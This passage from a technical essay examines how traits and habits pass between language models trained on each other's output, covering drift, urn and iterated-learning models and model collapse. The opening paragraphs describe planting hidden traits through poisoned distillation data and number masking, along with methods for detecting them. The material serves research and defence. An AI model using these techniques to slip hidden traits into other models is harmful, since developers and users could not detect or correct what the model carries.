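By late 2026, researchers could often identify a hidden trait without knowing what to look for. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the phantom transfer data to develop GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait unaided. They chose this data because it comes in poisoned and clean versions, but a developer with a suspicious dataset will seldom have a clean version to compare it with. They explain that tracing the trait to particular examples is harder when the signal is faint and spread across the whole dataset.

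Other methods examine how training changed the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the change in a student's weights with directions that represent particular words to identify the trait without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) estimates the direction in which the trait moved the student's weights, then exaggerates it, so that a student with a hidden love of owls starts to mention owls in answers about other things. Moving the weights the opposite way removes the trait. The method's guarantee depends on assumptions about the trait, so a student that passes this test could still have picked up a trait that violates them.

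### Random numbers with no teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They took nearly 20,000 requests to continue a list and filled in the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999. They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on all of them and estimated how much learning to predict each number pushed the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal.

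The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but *masked* the 27% of numbers that most strongly pushed the model away from elephants. A masked number stays in the text, but the model is not trained to predict it. They did the same for 16 other animals.

| Animal | Named as favourite before training | After masking the numbers that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
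| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Masking the numbers that favoured an animal cut its rate to about zero, while masking random numbers made almost no difference. The method worked less well for snakes and dragons, which reached only 6% to 8%. Masking any tenth of the ranking had roughly the effect its position would suggest, so the elephant effect did not come from a few special numbers.

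No teacher had hidden anything in these lists, so the link between certain numbers and elephants must have been in the model already. Any links that came from human culture, such as the one between 666 and the devil, would appear in every model trained on human text. But Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differ between models, even models trained with the same recipe but with different random starting weights and a different data order. The links are therefore accidents of a particular training run, and only models descended from that run can be expected to share them.

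The numbers that matter may also change quickly within a lineage. When Long and Paulo ranked the numbers using the model as Meta released it, before any training on random lists, masking raised the elephant rate to only 25–28%. A single training pass over the lists had evidently changed which numbers mattered, although this ranking still worked well for making elephants less popular.

Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and are unsure why the method works. They chose the numbers with the elephant in mind, so the result doesn't suggest that losing some data by chance would change a model's tastes. The method works best on models that read a multi-digit number as one token, as Llama 3's digit-grouping rule allows. So a convention copied from an earlier tokenizer can affect how well this kind of influence works.

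### Which successors are exposed

A model fine-tuned from the same weights as its teacher can pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them, which mostly doesn't happen when a company trains a model with different starting weights on a rival's text. Cursor's Composer 2.5, for example, started from the weights of Kimi K2.5. If Cursor trained it on Kimi's answers, those answers could in principle carry traits that no filter would find. A model built on Llama would be much less likely to pick up such hidden traits from the same answers, though it could still pick up visible habits and the broader associations behind phantom transfer.

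The risk is probably greatest among open models, because thousands of developers fine-tune the same few base models and train on one another's datasets. LoRA is popular with these developers because of its low cost, and it is the method with which Blank and colleagues found the effect. Nobody has shown how much this matters outside the laboratory. Yu and colleagues criticize most experiments on hidden transfer for being small and using artificially steered teachers, and a real dataset would mix one teacher's text with a lot of other material.

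A trait that depends on these accidental links is unlikely to survive when a developer pretrains a new model from fresh random weights. The old model's number lists then lose their hidden meaning, even if the developer reuses all of them. OpenAI says it did not make GPT-6 Astra by modifying an earlier model, so the text it took from GPT-5.5 could have passed on goblins, but probably not a preference hidden in numbers. A developer who wants to keep the old weights can instead take training answers from an unrelated model, which prevents this kind of transfer but lets in any visible habits the other model has.

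## What happens over many generations of training on model output

A habit that passes from one model to the next may die out a few generations later, or it may spread until every model has it. Few experiments follow a chain of models for more than ten generations, so predictions about longer chains rely on mathematical models from genetics and linguistics. The simplest of these describe a harmless habit, such as opening an answer with "Certainly!" instead of "Sure!".

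### Spread by chance

In the Wright-Fisher model of population genetics, each generation is a fixed-size random sample of the previous one. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, explains that one variant eventually takes over the whole population even though none has an advantage. Geneticists call this random change *drift*.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same mathematics to a very simple language model that learns by counting. If three of the model's ten training examples open with "Certainly!", the model opens 30% of its own answers that way, and the next model learns from ten of those answers.

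Suppose 20% of a model's answers open with "Certainly!" and the next model learns from ten randomly chosen answers. The chance that none of the ten opens with the phrase is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, in which case the phrase disappears permanently. In other chains of models, its share rises. The average share across many chains stays at 20% because random sampling is unbiased. But every chain eventually ends at 0% or 100%, so "Certainly!" must take over in 20% of them. A neutral habit's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share.

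How long this takes depends on n, the number of examples each model learns from. Let H₀ be the chance that two answers picked at random at the start open differently. Seddik and colleagues prove that after m generations the average chance is

Hₘ = H₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵐ

This chance halves in about seven generations with ten examples, and in 693 with 1,000. The longest chains that Hong and colleagues found in developers' reports had nine steps, so drift alone can hardly have changed the share of a phrase that appears in many thousands of training examples. Drift matters more for rare habits, such as how a model refuses a request in a language with little text. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) argue that chance likewise affects rare words more in human speech, because learners hear fewer examples of them.

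Real networks don't copy their training examples this exactly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several kinds of network with the Wright-Fisher model and finds drift plus a consistent bias. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. The variety in their output shrank more slowly than it would under drift alone, and a habit that had disappeared could come back.

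### A small advantage

Training may also favour a habit slightly, for instance because a reward model tends to score it higher. If each generation multiplies the odds of the habit by 1 + s, then after t generations

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

The table starts with a habit that appears in 1% of answers.

| Advantage per generation (s) | Share after 5 generations | Share after 10 generations | Generations to reach 50% |
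|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 462 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 48 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 37% | 11 |
| 100% | 24% | 91% | 7 |

At two or three generations a year, a habit with a 10% advantage would take about 20 years to reach half of all answers. Rewards can give a habit a much larger advantage. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT nearly tripled after one release, which is far too large a change to attribute to drift in a product with so many users.

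Chance can still eliminate a favoured habit while it is rare. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's approximation for the probability that a variant with starting share p takes over is

(1 − e^(−2nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2ns))

With 1,000 examples, a 1% advantage and a starting share of 1%, the habit takes over in about 18% of chains, compared with 1% if it is neutral. With 100,000 examples, it is almost certain to take over, given enough generations. With larger datasets, the outcome therefore depends less on luck and more on any small bias in training.

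### When old text stays in the pool

Drift leads to a takeover only because each generation's text replaces the last. But much of the text on the web stays there, and the next crawl collects it again. Mathematicians describe this kind of process with *Pólya's urn*. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Here, the balls stand for web pages and the colours for two phrases.

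The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 100 balls, adding one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 50 of each, the final share is within about five points of 50% in two thirds of cases.

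The proportion of each colour in the urn becomes fixed, but neither colour disappears, unlike in Arthur's model of lock-in, where all new adopters end up choosing the same technology. For phrases that people already used, human writing from before the first chatbots works like a large initial stock of balls, so it takes a lot of model text to change their share much. A phrase that only chatbots use, such as "As an AI language model", had almost no initial stock, so the first widely posted answers could have had a large effect on how common it became.

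Seddik and colleagues simulated both situations with 100 chains of 500 generations and ten examples per generation. When each model learned only from its predecessor, the chains ended in models that produced only a single token. Learning from the last few models delayed this but did not prevent it. When the examples came from a pool of the original data and the output of all earlier models, only one of the 100 chains produced a single-token model. Models trained on the pool still moved away from the original data at first, then stopped.

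### Learners with a bias

In the drift and urn models, learners copy without bias. Linguists have long studied biased learners in work on *iterated learning*, where each learner learns a language from the previous learner's output and some languages are easier to learn than others. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) describes the learner's bias as a *prior*, the probability the learner gives to each language before seeing any evidence. The prior need not be innate. It includes everything that makes some languages easier to acquire than others, such as the learner's limited memory or knowledge from elsewhere.

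Their main example has two languages, A and B, which use the same word for half of all objects. Each learner hears one word for one object, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. The prior gives A a probability of 60%. Suppose the previous learner spoke B:

| Example the learner hears | How often this happens | Probability of A after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fits both languages equally well | 50% | 60% |
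| Fits B better | 47.5% | 7% |
| Fits A better, because of a mistake | 2.5% | 97% |

What happens next depends on how the learner chooses. One kind of learner samples, choosing A with exactly the probability in the last column. Another kind always takes the likelier language, so it chooses A in the first and third cases and B in the second. The formulas give these results for a chain that starts with a speaker of B:

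| Generation | Chance of A if learners sample | Chance of A if learners take the likelier language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| Long run | 60% | 95% |

The starting language makes no difference in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains of samplers converge to the prior, whatever the languages and however much data each learner receives, as long as learners can move from one language to the other. Learners who choose the likelier language instead exaggerate the prior. In this example, any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of A leads to the same 95%, so a very slight preference could produce a nearly universal convention.

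How quickly the chain forgets its starting language depends on how many examples are ambiguous and how often speakers make mistakes. In the example, half of the starting language's influence disappears in less than one generation because so many examples are ambiguous. If the two languages never agreed and speakers made only one mistake in a thousand, the same loss would take about 166 generations. With no overlap and no mistakes, the chain would never leave its starting language, which is the closest this model comes to a frozen accident. A chat template is much nearer to that extreme than a turn of phrase is, because software inserts the same markers in every conversation, while any particular answer could have come from a model that often uses "Certainly!" or from one that doesn't.

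More data also slows forgetting. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain of learners can preserve what it started with if each one trains slightly longer than the last. Developers have increased their training data much faster than that, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, though for other reasons and with a lot of new text each time.

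People in laboratory chains behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish (2007) had each participant learn the relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations, the chains converged on the relationship people find most natural, in which one quantity rises in proportion to the other.

Researchers have run similar chains with language models by prompting alone, feeding a model's estimate back to it as the next observation. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that inferring a model's prior from such a chain assumes that the model samples, and examines whether models sample or decide deterministically. Developers partly control this through a setting called *temperature*. A model chooses its most probable tokens more often at a low temperature, so training data generated this way should exaggerate the model's existing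 habits.

### Chains of trained models

The best-known experiments with trained models are by Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper in *Nature* popularised the term "model collapse". In the process they describe, as summarised in *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), models first under-represent rare patterns while their average performance looks stable. Later generations become less varied and less accurate, and some produce nonsense.

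In most of these early experiments, each model's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, had each model write an equally large set of new stories, and then trained the next model. The table gives the loss on unseen stories (lower is better) for a model with 9 million weights. The loss started at 1.82.

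| Training text for the next model | Temperature | Loss in generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| New stories only | 1.0 | 2.39 |
| New stories only | 0.3 | 5.82 |
| New stories only, with a larger set each time | 1.0 | 2.18 |
| New stories added to all earlier ones | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| New stories added to all earlier ones | 0.3 | 1.75 |

Keeping the old stories prevented the collapse, and the third row shows that this wasn't just because the dataset grew. The large loss at low temperature fits the prediction that choosing the most likely output exaggerates a bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so retaining a fixed starting dataset seems to have been enough even though that data was itself synthetic.

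Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model in which each generation's output adds random error. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first model's if each dataset replaces the last, but only 1.63 times if all the data are kept. That multiple never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. The same effect makes late draws from the urn unimportant, and it means that errors from the first generations never disappear.

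Keeping the data doesn't preserve every detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, the faces still varied in major ways but no longer had glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so a model can stop generating a rare feature without losing the ability to produce it.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used larger models and looked at which features disappear first. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 passages, had each model write 50,000 passages to train the next generation, and continued for ten generations, with five repeats. Each generation started from the original base model, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next.

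In the LLaMA chains, the rarest quarter of 50 grammatical constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rarer irregular verbs also became regular sooner. Rare forms such as "wrung" had been replaced by regular ones such as "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" was still in use in the tenth. Guo and colleagues also ran chains that began with artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. On a scale of how systematically sentence structure matches meaning, the natural text fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the artificial text from 0.52 to 0.33.

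They take this as a sign that the chains converged on the models' prior and the starting point no longer influenced them. That is plausible, though texts with similar scores can still differ in many other ways. The design also makes the starting point's influence easier to lose, because each return to the original base model restores its biases and no old text remains in the pool. If developers instead fine-tuned each model from the last, an acquired habit could persist for longer.

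*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the longest chain, which also used the smallest networks. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) trained 300 generations of ten simple networks each on the meanings of words like "some" and "most". Human languages favour meanings that stay true as the number of cases grows, such as "at least three", over those that don't, such as "an even number". A single network learns the favoured kind only somewhat more easily, but the chains started with random meanings and ended with almost entirely the favoured kind.

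Evidence from these chains may not carry over to the largest models. *Position* (2026), an article on the risks of model collapse for communities with little text online, considers it plausible that real outcomes will be better than small datasets and theory suggest. It also notes that iterated learning makes human languages more regular and easier to learn, so the loss of rare forms isn't purely harmful. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), however, argues that the process slowly adapts text to the preferences of models rather than those of people.

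### The effect of checking synthetic text

Developers usually check synthetic data before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the checking must be in a simple case where each answer is either right or wrong. Let p be the share of wrong answers, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently

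p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, an idealised student trained on a teacher's filtered answers learns the task perfectly if the teacher's error rate is below a certain threshold, and fails completely if it is above. The threshold depends on the checker that filters the answers, and is 75% for a checker that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

They then trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, which it got right about 20% of the time. A new network trained on 10 million of the first network's unchecked answers was less accurate than the first. Discarding all the wrong answers nearly doubled the accuracy. A second experiment used news summaries written by Llama 2. Selecting summaries with Llama 2 itself helped, but selecting them with the stronger Llama 3 helped no more than choosing at random, which shows that a model that writes better isn't always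 better at checking.

Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast over ten generations. Their measure of systematic structure stayed at 0.48 when they kept the 70% of passages that a separate model rated most useful, but was 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. The latter score was the same as for their chains from artificial text and almost the same as with no filtering.

These checks protect abilities, but testing for correctness doesn't directly favor or penalize a harmless habit. It can still spread a habit that happens to accompany correct answers. Suppose one teacher always writes "Certainly!" and answers 80% of questions correctly, while another never writes it and answers 60% correctly. If each answers 1,000 questions and the developer keeps only the correct answers, 57% of the remaining 1,400 contain the phrase, up from half. Geneticists call a similar effect *hitchhiking*. The phrase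 may not keep spreading, though. If a student model trained on these answers uses "Certainly!" equally often in right and wrong answers, filtering the student's answers for correctness won't make the phrase more common.

### Which conditions match current practice

Fresh human text works against all these processes by pulling a habit back towards the rate at which people have it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* compares real data to immigration. Suppose that a share h of each generation's training text comes from people, who have a habit at the low rate u, and that training multiplies its rate in the rest by 1 + s. While the habit is rare, its rate x changes in each generation to

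(1 − h)(1 + s)x + hu

With 30% human text and a 10% advantage, the habit levels off at 1.3 times its rate in human text. With a 100% advantage, model output alone would increase the habit by 40% each generation, so it becomes common despite the human text. The threshold between these two outcomes is an advantage of about 43%.

| Condition | Effect on a harmless habit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
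| Few examples per generation | Chance soon removes it or makes it universal | Rare languages and unusual requests |
| Developers keep old text | Its early share tends to persist | Web crawls, and post-training datasets that developers reuse |
| Ambiguous examples and a contrary bias | Models forget it within a few generations | Turns of phrase and tone |
| Identical examples every time | It persists for a very long time | Chat markers and formats for calling tools |
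| A reward or checker that favours it | It can spread within a few releases | Reinforcement learning and selection of synthetic answers |
| Plenty of fresh human text | It returns towards the human rate | Most pretraining, but few SFT answers |

Pretraining usually supplies a lot of human text, since most crawlable web pages still showed no sign of AI writing in August 2026. Old pages also remain available alongside new ones. Both conditions make collapse unlikely. In SFT, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones, so h is close to zero and even a modest advantage can accumulate. However, developers can replace an SFT dataset completely, which they can't do with the web.

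Companies that have never used each other's models still train on many of the same web pages, which probably gives their models similar priors. If so, iterated learning could lead separate lineages to the same habit from different starting points. The habit would then be common because models learn it easily, even if it were useless and no developer had copied it from another.
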